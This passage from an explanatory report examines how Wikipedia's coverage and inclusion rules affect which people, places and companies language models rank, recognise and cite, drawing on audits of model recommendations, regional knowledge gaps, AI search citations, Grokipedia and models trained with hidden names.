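Better evidence can reduce both mistakes. A recent satellite image would show that a supposed village is a single pump in a field, or that a village no journalist has written about has real houses. Editors look at such images when they debate whether to delete an article.

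## How coverage shapes what models rank as important

A model can contain information about someone and still never mention them. In *One world, one opinion?*, Goethals and Rhue (2024) asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 to name the greatest or most influential people in 15 professions, in ten languages. Alan Turing appeared in 96% of the 750 answers about computer scientists and Donald Knuth in 18%. All three models could surely have described Knuth if asked about him, but a student who asks only for the greatest computer scientists may never learn his name.

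The two kinds of question depend on different probabilities. "Who is Donald Knuth?" supplies the name and asks for the field. "Who are the great computer scientists?" supplies the field and asks for the name. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(name | field) = P(field | name) × P(name) / P(field).

Suppose an obscure chemist is mentioned 50 times in a training collection, always in connection with chemistry, and Marie Curie is mentioned 20,000 times, half of them in that connection. A model could learn the obscure chemist's field perfectly, but Curie's name would still be 200 times as likely to follow the word "chemist" (10,000 / 50). An article about someone may therefore be enough for a model to recognize them but have almost no effect on how highly it ranks them.

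### Signals of importance

Wikipedia doesn't rank its subjects, but researchers build rankings from traces that editors and readers leave.

| Signal | What it measures | How it could affect which names a model produces first |
|---|---|---|
| Article length | How much editors have written | More text connects the name with its field |
| Incoming links | How many other articles point to the subject | The name recurs in articles on broader topics, such as the history of chemistry |
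| Language editions | How many Wikipedias have an article | The name appears in more of a multilingual model's training text |
| Page views | How often people read the article | No direct effect, since the article's text doesn't include them |

Incoming links are probably the closest match to an open question, because they put the name in text about the field. But they can mislead. *Interactions of cultures and top people of Wikipedia* (2014) ranks historical figures by links in 24 language editions, and Carl Linnaeus is near the top along with Plato, Jesus and Napoleon, probably because many articles on species credit him with naming them. Training on thousands of these credits might not make a model list him among the great scientists.

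Page views are a popular measure of fame, but they work better for some subjects than others. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models an open question about each of 4,685 people, tools and other entities. They scored each entity by the share of models that gave a correct, specific fact not contained in the question. The scores correlated with page views at 0.83 for actors and 0.86 for athletes, but at only 0.11 for computer science professors. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) suggests one reason for such mismatches: models can learn a lot about something prominent in specialist, non-English or synthetic text even if few people view its article.

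Having an article at all explained about 10% of the variation in recognition among Li and Shi's less prominent researchers. That sounds small, but only 8% of them had one, and

share explained = *p*(1 − *p*) × *d*² / *σ*²,

where *p* is the share with an article, *d* the gap in average recognition between the two groups and *σ* the standard deviation of the scores. If *σ* were 30 percentage points, which is a guess, the gap would be about 35 points. So the figure is compatible with a large difference, though fame could still explain it.

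### Choosing the famous one despite the facts

Popularity can sway a model's judgement even when the model has the relevant facts. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open models to compare pairs of things by size, such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for each number. The models' answers often contradicted their own numbers, and the models would have been right more often if they had used those numbers to choose.

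To isolate popularity, which they measured by page views, Lehmann and colleagues selected comparisons in which the larger thing was the more popular one exactly half the time. They balanced the order of the names, word associations and the accuracy of the model's own numbers in the same way. They then calculated

risk ratio = P(correct | larger thing is more popular) / P(correct | larger thing is less popular).

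Models were roughly 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when popularity favored the correct answer as when it favored the wrong one. For example, a model with 60% accuracy when popularity favored the wrong answer would have 66% to 75% accuracy when it favored the correct one. The order of the names usually affected answers more than popularity did, and reasoning step by step made the models rely more on their own numbers. The largest model tested had only 32 billion parameters. The test items came mostly from the most popular entities in Wikidata, so the bias could be larger or smaller for obscure ones.

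### Which scholars models recommend

Rankings matter more when models recommend experts, because they can affect who gets students, invitations and jobs. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six open models to recommend physicists. The models mostly named real scientists, but favoured senior and highly cited ones and under-represented Asian scientists.

In a second audit under the same title, Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, queried 22 models twice a day for 31 days and checked the names against the American Physical Society's publication records. They measured how closely a list matched the profession by

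parity = 1 − ½ × Σ |share of the list − share of the profession|,

adding up over the groups. If women were 20% of physicists and 10% of a list, parity would be 0.9. Requests for a balanced list made the names more diverse but less often real. A higher temperature, the setting that makes a model's word choices more random, changed the names from one answer to the next without drawing on a wider range of people. None of the changes that a user could make improved both accuracy and parity.

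The third and largest audit, *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), sent 43 models 928,800 requests for lists of scholars in six disciplines, varying who was supposedly asking and what they wanted. The choice of model accounted for only 2% to 7% of the explained variation in four measures of who appeared on the lists. The number of names requested and the user's stated country mattered much more. Requests that gave Japan as the user's country produced the most highly cited scholars and the most homogeneous lists, although some of this may be an error, because databases easily merge different people whose romanised names match.

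A preference for highly cited people isn't necessarily a bias here, because the prompt asked for scholars with "clear evidence of independent and impactful research". A list that mirrored all 6.7 million authors in the comparison data would have ignored that request. The results on seniority are better evidence of bias. When Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues asked for senior professors, they generally got them, but when they asked for junior ones, they often got established names instead.

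These audits compare scholars by citations, publications and demographic traits. To provide any evidence about inclusion rules, they would also need to record which scholars have a Wikipedia article and match them with equally cited scholars who don't.

### Gaps between countries

Where someone works also predicts whether models recognise them. In Li and Shi's data, the average recognition rate for computer science professors was 64% in the United States, 33% in China and 26% in India, without adjusting for citations. Among professors with similar citation counts, models recognised those at MIT and Berkeley more often than those at the San Diego and Irvine campuses of the University of California. Li and Shi attribute the gaps to the amount of English text around a person, such as newsletters, podcasts and tutorials, which is plausible, but they didn't measure that text directly.

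Models' knowledge of countries is similarly uneven. WorldBench (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) tested models' recall of World Bank statistics. According to *BRoverbs* (2025), error rates were notably higher for poorer countries, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa. *TiEBe* (2025), which has more than 23,000 questions about events in 23 regions, found large regional gaps in every model it tested. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) found that every model tested judged statements from the Global North more accurately than those from the Global South.

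The gaps between regions were still there in October 2026. *ListQA* (2026), which tests whether models can produce complete factual lists, reports the worst results for Africa and Asia. South America was among the best regions, so national wealth can't be the whole explanation. The test takes its material from Wikipedia, and 78% of its items concern North America. If 2% of the items concerned Africa, a model could raise its African score from 30% to 60% and gain only 0.6 points overall, which gives developers little reason to work on it.

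More text about a place doesn't always make a model favour it. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) sorted Arab names, foods and places by how often they occurred in training text. In Arabic, models' preference for Western alternatives was strongest when the Arab entities were the most frequent ones, even in sentences about Arab culture. Some frequent names have other meanings, so a high count may include many sentences about something else.

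### What other language editions add

A person missing from English Wikipedia may have an article in another edition. Johnson and Lescak (2022), in *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research*, say editions differ partly because of the sources available to editors and the use of translation tools and bots. The editions also draw on different research. *Evaluating the diversity of scientific discourse on twenty-one multilingual Wikipedias* (2025) finds that 21 editions together cite about 3.5 million publications, of which the English edition cites about 2 million.

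But a Wikipedia edition's article count can greatly overstate what a model could learn from it. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) took filters that developers normally use on web pages and applied them to every edition except the English one. The filters removed 29% of the articles but only 12% of the characters, so the discarded articles were shorter on average. The Yorùbá edition lost almost 60% of its articles as exact duplicates, many of which contained only the word for "reference". Near-duplicates made up 80% of the Cebuano edition, which was mostly written by bots.

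In the Dagbani edition, written in a language of Ghana, 48 places had articles with identical text. A developer who removes duplicates would keep only one, so 47 places would disappear from this source even though editors had accepted them all. The lost articles contained very little information, but some may have been the only Dagbani pages about those places.

These stubs also make the number of language editions a less reliable measure of fame. When a bot creates an article about a village in both Swedish and Cebuano, the village's count rises by two even though no person has taken an interest in it. Some small editions are good, though. Tatariya and colleagues' highest quality group includes 113 editions in the least-resourced languages, probably because volunteers look after them carefully.

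### Asking in another language

Asking a question in a different language sometimes changes whom models name, mainly when the subject has a local candidate who is less famous elsewhere. In *Same question, different history*, 11 models answered questions about 21 disputed inventions. They named Alexander Popov as a claimant to the radio in 85% of answers in Russian, but in about half of those in other languages. They named Bi Sheng as a claimant to printing 19 percentage points more often in Chinese. Alexander Graham Bell and the Wright brothers came up almost every time in every language.

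Other lists hardly changed with the language of the request. The "Top 100" lists in *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models* (2025) didn't include significantly more Chinese entries when the request was in Chinese. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues found that models recommended almost the same scholars in English, German and Spanish, but that naming the user's country changed the recommendations. Goethals and Rhue found that Isaac Newton was the mathematician named most often in all ten languages they tested, but answers about poets and political figures varied more.

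The language of a question seems to affect which names a model gives more than which names it knows. When Li and Shi repeated their questions in Chinese for 240 entities, no group's recognition rate changed by more than four percentage points. The comparison is only suggestive because the studies used different people. However, the small Persian model that Oji and colleagues trained struggled to use what it had learned in English. A user who wants local names from a large model may get better results by stating the country than by switching languages.

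### The world's attention or compounding selection

The best defence of these rankings is that they reflect how much attention people already give each subject. Someone who asks for the most famous physicist wants Einstein, and a model that named a forgotten lecturer would be wrong. Wikipedia coverage also tracks real achievement in some fields. *Pantheon 1.0, a manually verified dataset of globally famous biographies* (2015) ranks people partly by their number of language editions, and its measures matched the records of racing drivers, tennis players, swimmers and chess players. But sports have clear results, and the match may be looser for poets or chemists.

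Text also captures only part of what people pay attention to. Li and Shi tested whether models recognised a Chinese-language website that tracked American visa appointments and had a peak audience of nearly a million. Only 39% of the models did, fewer than recognised software projects with far smaller audiences. People had told each other what the site did but had seldom written its name.

Critics can reply that selection compounds. For two equally accomplished groups of chemists, the final advantage of one over the other is roughly

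press coverage × encyclopedia coverage × training text × naming by the model,

where each term is the extra advantage that the group gains at that stage. If newspapers cover one group twice as much and each later stage adds a factor of 1.3, the group ends up 4.4 times as likely to appear in an answer. The defence predicts that every factor after the first is about 1.

There is evidence that some of the later factors exceed 1. Editors nominate women's biographies for deletion faster than men's, a quality filter gave lower scores to school newspapers from rural areas, and Lehmann and colleagues found that models favour popular things when choosing. Models also attach invented references to prominent scientists, which could feed into later training text. But each result concerns a different group, and a stage can have the opposite effect, as when deduplication removes many repeated copies of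 text about famous people.

The last stage, when the model picks a name, can exaggerate a lead by itself. If training gives one name a probability of 60% and its rival 40%, a model that always picks the likelier name will give the first one every time. This can't explain everything, since Espín-Noboa and Méndez didn't get a broader range of physicists by making the choice more random.

Many audits can't show whether models concentrate on a few famous names more than people do. Goethals and Rhue found that a single person dominated the models' answers for every profession, but they had no human answers for comparison, and people asked to name computer scientists might also converge on Turing. They suggest surveying speakers of each language. The survey would have to ask for lists as long as the models', which averaged nearly five names for computer scientists. The names would also need to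 be counted carefully, because the published results count "Tim Berners" and "Lee" as two people.

Other designs isolate one stage. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) gives a model a set of papers and changes only their signs of authority, so any change in its recommendation must come from those signs. For the earlier stages, researchers could follow the same two groups through news archives, Wikipedia and an open training dataset, and calculate the advantage at each stage.

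The choice of people to study also matters. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) takes its political figures from Pantheon, which suits a study of how models describe famous people but leaves out anyone without a Wikipedia article. A developer that withheld articles about some obscure people from training could also ask the model for lists. The questions would have to be narrow, such as asking for chemists from one town, because these people wouldn't make a worldwide top ten even with an article.

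## Whether searching the web frees a model from the rules

Suppose Wikipedia's editors have deleted the article on Tarnbeck Boats, and a user asks an assistant who founded the company. An assistant with web search could find the founder's name in a regional newspaper's feature on the company, even if the company never appeared in its training data. If assistants did this reliably, inclusion rules would hardly matter to their users.

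The argument depends on four premises: that the model searches, that the search finds a page about the entity, that the model trusts the page, and that it reports the page accurately. The chance of getting a correct answer this way is

P(searches) × P(finds a page | searches) × P(trusts it | finds it) × P(reports it accurately | trusts it).

If each step worked 90% of the time, the whole chain would work only 66% of the time. Inclusion rules can still affect answers at any step that works less well for excluded entities.

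### From the question to the answer

Models often answer without searching. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, asked small models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity commercial questions every day for 90 days in 2026. ChatGPT's model cited nothing in 31% of its answers about American home internet, a market with a few large brands, and in about 65% of its answers about software from little-known vendors. Repeating the questions showed that when the model cited nothing, it usually hadn't searched. So it seems to have searched less often for the little-known vendors, although the questions also differed in other ways.

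The consumer products may search more often. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) typed 712 questions about politics, health and the environment into ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, with ChatGPT's web search switched on. Only 8.8% of the answers had no citations.

Whether a search finds Tarnbeck Boats depends on the question. "Who founded Tarnbeck Boats?" gives the model a name to search for, but "Who builds good small fishing boats?" doesn't. Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT's model which brands it would recommend without searching. The model's search queries included those brands 67% of the time, compared with 11% for other brands. What a model learned in training therefore affects what it searches for, and a company missing from its training data starts at a disadvantage.

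Among the little-known software vendors, the odds that an answer named a vendor were about 40 times higher when the answer cited a third-party page that named the vendor. For the large internet providers, they were only about four times higher. These are correlations, but they suggest that obscure companies depend heavily on other people's pages, which could include a Wikipedia article or a review in a trade magazine.

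A model may also give a page too little or too much weight. In another experiment, Chen and Koudas gave ChatGPT's model fixed descriptions of five products, changed the brand names, and told it that the names were random. The same description reached the model's top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. Fame wasn't always an advantage. The large cable company Spectrum did worse when the model was given its name, and the small vendor Loopio did better.

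*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of too much trust. A Google AI Overview, the summary above Google's search results, named the winner of a boxing match that hadn't happened yet. Only one of its sources, a post from a satirical sports account, supported this. The chatbots that treated bixonimania as real made a similar mistake.

Accurate reporting is the best-measured step. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the cited pages. They found 11.0% unsupported. For 7.0%, no cited page that their program could read mentioned the point, though this figure may be slightly too high because the program didn't read social media posts. Another 2.7% contradicted a source, and for 1.4% the sources disagreed. Overviews with better sources were hardly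 more accurate. WildHallucinations also included cases where a model retrieved the right text but didn't follow it.

### How much AI search relies on Wikipedia

*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared AI Overviews, ordinary Google results and GPT-4o-mini with web search on 11,000 questions. The table shows its results alongside those of the two other audits that measured Wikipedia's share.

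| Audit | Tool | Wikipedia's share |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews | 4.4% of citations, second to YouTube |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Four chatbots | 3.6% of citations, the most of any site |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini with search | Cited for 49% of questions |
| Huang and colleagues | AI Overviews | Cited for 28% of questions |
| Huang and colleagues | Ordinary Google search | Listed for 81% of questions |

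The first two rows count citations and the others count questions, so they disagree less than they seem to:

share of answers citing Wikipedia ≤ citations per answer × Wikipedia's share of citations.

The Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected had an average of 8.1 citations each, so at most 36% of them could have cited Wikipedia. For the chatbots, the limit is about a third.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the remaining gap. Huang and colleagues used Natural Questions, which Google built from searches that returned a Wikipedia page near the top. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, half of them about sport.

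Counting citations may understate Wikipedia's influence, because Huang and colleagues also found that the summaries reflected Wikipedia's content more than the content of other cited pages. The difference was 2.6 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 5.4 for AI Overviews. Some of this difference may come from the method, which favoured long pages by scoring each page on its best-matching passage.

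AI search also draws on less popular sites than ordinary search does, which could help excluded entities. In tests from December 2025, Grossman and colleagues found that Google's top result came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 53% of questions. The figure was 40% for the first source in an AI Overview and 33% for Gemini. The three systems also shared few sources. On average, only 18% of the pages that either Google's results or the Overview used for a question appeared in both. AI systems seem to share few news sources too. *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Yang of more than 366,000 citations, in which models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google cited different news sources.

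Some of the less popular pages are machine-written. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran a detection program on the sources they could read and classed about 16% as AI-generated. The true share may be higher, because in a test the program missed almost a third of the articles from sites that reporters had identified as AI-written. A search for Tarnbeck Boats that finds the port's website may therefore also find a page that a model made up. Users are unlikely to notice, since the Pew Research Center found that people clicked a source in an AI summary on only 1% of visits.

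### Search panels and shared names

Google has often copied the short description in a search panel from the subject's Wikipedia article, so it has no ready-made text when the article is missing. It has begun to change this practice for celebrities. Wikify's *CONFIRMED*, an issue of a newsletter about Wikipedia from around early 2025, describes the actor Patricia Arquette's panel, which had an AI-written summary that cited Wikipedia, *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and a profile written by ChatGPT on a site called ThisResumeDoesNotExist. The newsletter gives only a few examples, but they show that a panel can draw on sources besides Wikipedia and that the alternative may be much worse.

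A missing article also makes it harder to match a name to the right person. Imagine a chemist named Anna Brandt with four web pages about her, and a novelist of the same name with 96. If a search returned ten pages in proportion to these numbers, the chance that none was about the chemist would be

0.96¹⁰ ≈ 66%.

A model could then give the novelist's birthplace as the chemist's and cite a real page for it. Adding "chemist" to the question would help a lot. So would a Wikipedia article titled "Anna Brandt (chemist)", because both the search engine and the model could use it to distinguish the two people. A Wikidata item could partly serve the same purpose. None of the audits above measured how often such mix-ups happen.

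### Grokipedia

If Wikipedia's rules are the problem, another encyclopedia with different rules might help. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk considers politically biased. The company's model, Grok, writes and revises the articles. Readers can suggest corrections but can't edit the text.

Grokipedia had 885,279 articles at launch, about 12% as many as English Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded nearly all of them and found that 56% carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. Some were exact copies, including the typing errors. Grokipedia mostly covered popular subjects, since the matching Wikipedia articles received about 69% of English Wikipedia's page views that month. In practice, this selection was stricter than a notability rule, and Tarnbeck Boats would probably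 not have qualified.

The source rules are looser. Triedman and Mantzarlis compared the two encyclopedias' citations using Wikipedia's own list of perennial sources.

| Wikipedia's rating of the source | Share of Wikipedia's citations | Share of Grokipedia's citations |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |

Wikipedia's editors wrote the list, so it naturally favours Wikipedia. But the result was similar with reliability scores that outside researchers had compiled from several expert ratings. Sources in the upper part of that scale made up 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. The worst sites were rare in both, although Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and Wikipedia never did. Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells access to Wikipedia's data,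 but the pair have published their data and code.

Researchers disagree about whether Grokipedia relies more on academic sources than Wikipedia does. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited and only two among Wikipedia's. In *Epistemic Substitution*, Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2025) examined nearly 600,000 citations in 1,000 pairs of heavily edited articles and found that Grokipedia relied proportionally less on academic work and journalism, and more on user-generated content and publications by charities and think tanks. They probably used the better method, classifying each cited work instead of each website, so that a scholarly book on Google Books counted as academic. Their current data are from September 2026, so Grokipedia may also have changed between the two studies.

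Other assistants have begun to use Grokipedia, at least for some questions. When Grossman and colleagues asked what individual American politicians were known for, Gemini 2.5 Flash cited Grokipedia more than ordinary Google search did. The evidence covers only one small model and one kind of question, but it means that Grok's choice of sources can affect the answers given to people who never visit Grokipedia.

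The best argument for Grokipedia is that a model doesn't depend on volunteers, so it could write about thousands of villages and chemists that Wikipedia's editors haven't got to. A second encyclopedia could also expose the first one's mistakes. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales accepts some criticism of its neutrality. Wilmot reports that he called its article on the "Gaza genocide" one of the worst he had seen in a long time. Competition may also help improve Wikipedia. According to Mehdizadeh and colleagues, Leung and Strumpf found that Wikipedia biographies received more human editing after a Grokipedia version appeared. Some of Grok's articles are also easier to read, such as the one on the Canadian actor Ellen David, whose career section on Wikipedia was one long sentence listing films.

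The first objection is that Grokipedia may not be independent of Wikipedia. If it adapts a Wikipedia article, the two articles together are no more evidence than one. Where Grok writes its own text, it tends to use weaker sources, and readers have less power to object. When Wales proposed a change to Wikipedia's Gaza article, other editors told him in public that he was just another editor. Grokipedia's readers can only send a suggestion for review. If Grok also chooses subjects that are already prominent in its training data or search results, Grokipedia will repeat omissions it could have corrected.

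### A model that doesn't learn names

Developers could also try to keep facts about particular entities out of a model's weights, so that it has to look them up. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tested this in July 2026 by hiding names during pretraining. The method works as follows:

1. A program finds the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in each training document.
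2. It replaces each name with a label such as PERSON467, and uses the same label whenever that name recurs in the document. Dates and numbers stay.
3. The model trains on the altered text, so it can learn how biographies work without learning whose biography it has read.
4. When a user asks a question, the program hides the names in the question and in any supporting documents, and puts the real names back into the answer.

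Cohen and colleagues trained pairs of models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters. The models in each pair were identical except that one was trained with names hidden. Both were then fine-tuned on each kind of test. In one pair, the model trained with hidden names averaged 2.9% on factual questions without supporting text, compared with 34.1% for the other model. When both received relevant text, the model trained with hidden names did better, averaging 48.1% against 43.1%.

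It also did better when it had to work from five passages that a search program had picked out of Wikipedia.

| Test | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 35.7 | 44.9 | 26% |
| TriviaQA | 52.8 | 63.4 | 20% |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 79.6 | 84.2 | 6% |

The knowledgeless model also abstained more often. When searching was optional, it searched for 56% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 41% for the ordinary model, and its share of unsupported answers fell from 21.5% to 13.2%. This bears on the first premise because a model with little stored knowledge has more reason to search.

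The gains don't seem to come from making training harder in general. Cohen and colleagues also tried hiding random words and swapping names for others of the same type, and neither helped nearly as much.

However, the model is almost useless on factual questions when it has no documents or the search fails. Developers would also have to train from scratch, because when the researchers continued training an ordinary model on text with hidden names, it still scored 28.5% without documents. The largest training collection had 20 billion tokens, a tiny amount by current standards, so the benefits may not carry over to large models. The program also missed 10% to 13% of names, and Cohen and colleagues think these were more often rare ones, so the model might remember a stray fact about an obscure subject such as Tarnbeck Boats but nothing about France.

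### From the training data to the search index

Hiding names weakens the influence of inclusion rules on a model's weights, but all of these retrieval tests searched only Wikipedia, which makes editors' decisions matter more than before. If the search found nothing, the ordinary model could still answer about a third of the questions from memory, while the knowledgeless model could answer about 3%. An entity with no article and no mention in other articles would be practically invisible to the knowledgeless model. This is close to the strong reading of the claim, that the rules determine what a model treats as real.

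A developer could avoid this by letting the model search the whole web, where a newspaper feature or a staff page would be enough. But a search index has its own inclusion rules. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, that Gemini never cited, though Google's ordinary search and AI Overviews did. All 21 had told Google not to use their pages for Gemini. These exclusions have nothing to do with notability, so they can hide well-documented subjects as easily as obscure ones.

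Blocks can also make a Wikipedia article more valuable. If the regional newspaper blocked Gemini, Gemini couldn't read its feature on Tarnbeck Boats, but it could still read a Wikipedia article that summarised the feature. If editors then deleted that article, Gemini could lose access to the summary too.

Search also makes editors' decisions take effect sooner, because a deleted article can disappear from search results as soon as the index updates. Corrections can appear just as quickly. If the newspaper lifted its block, an assistant could cite the feature within days, without new training.
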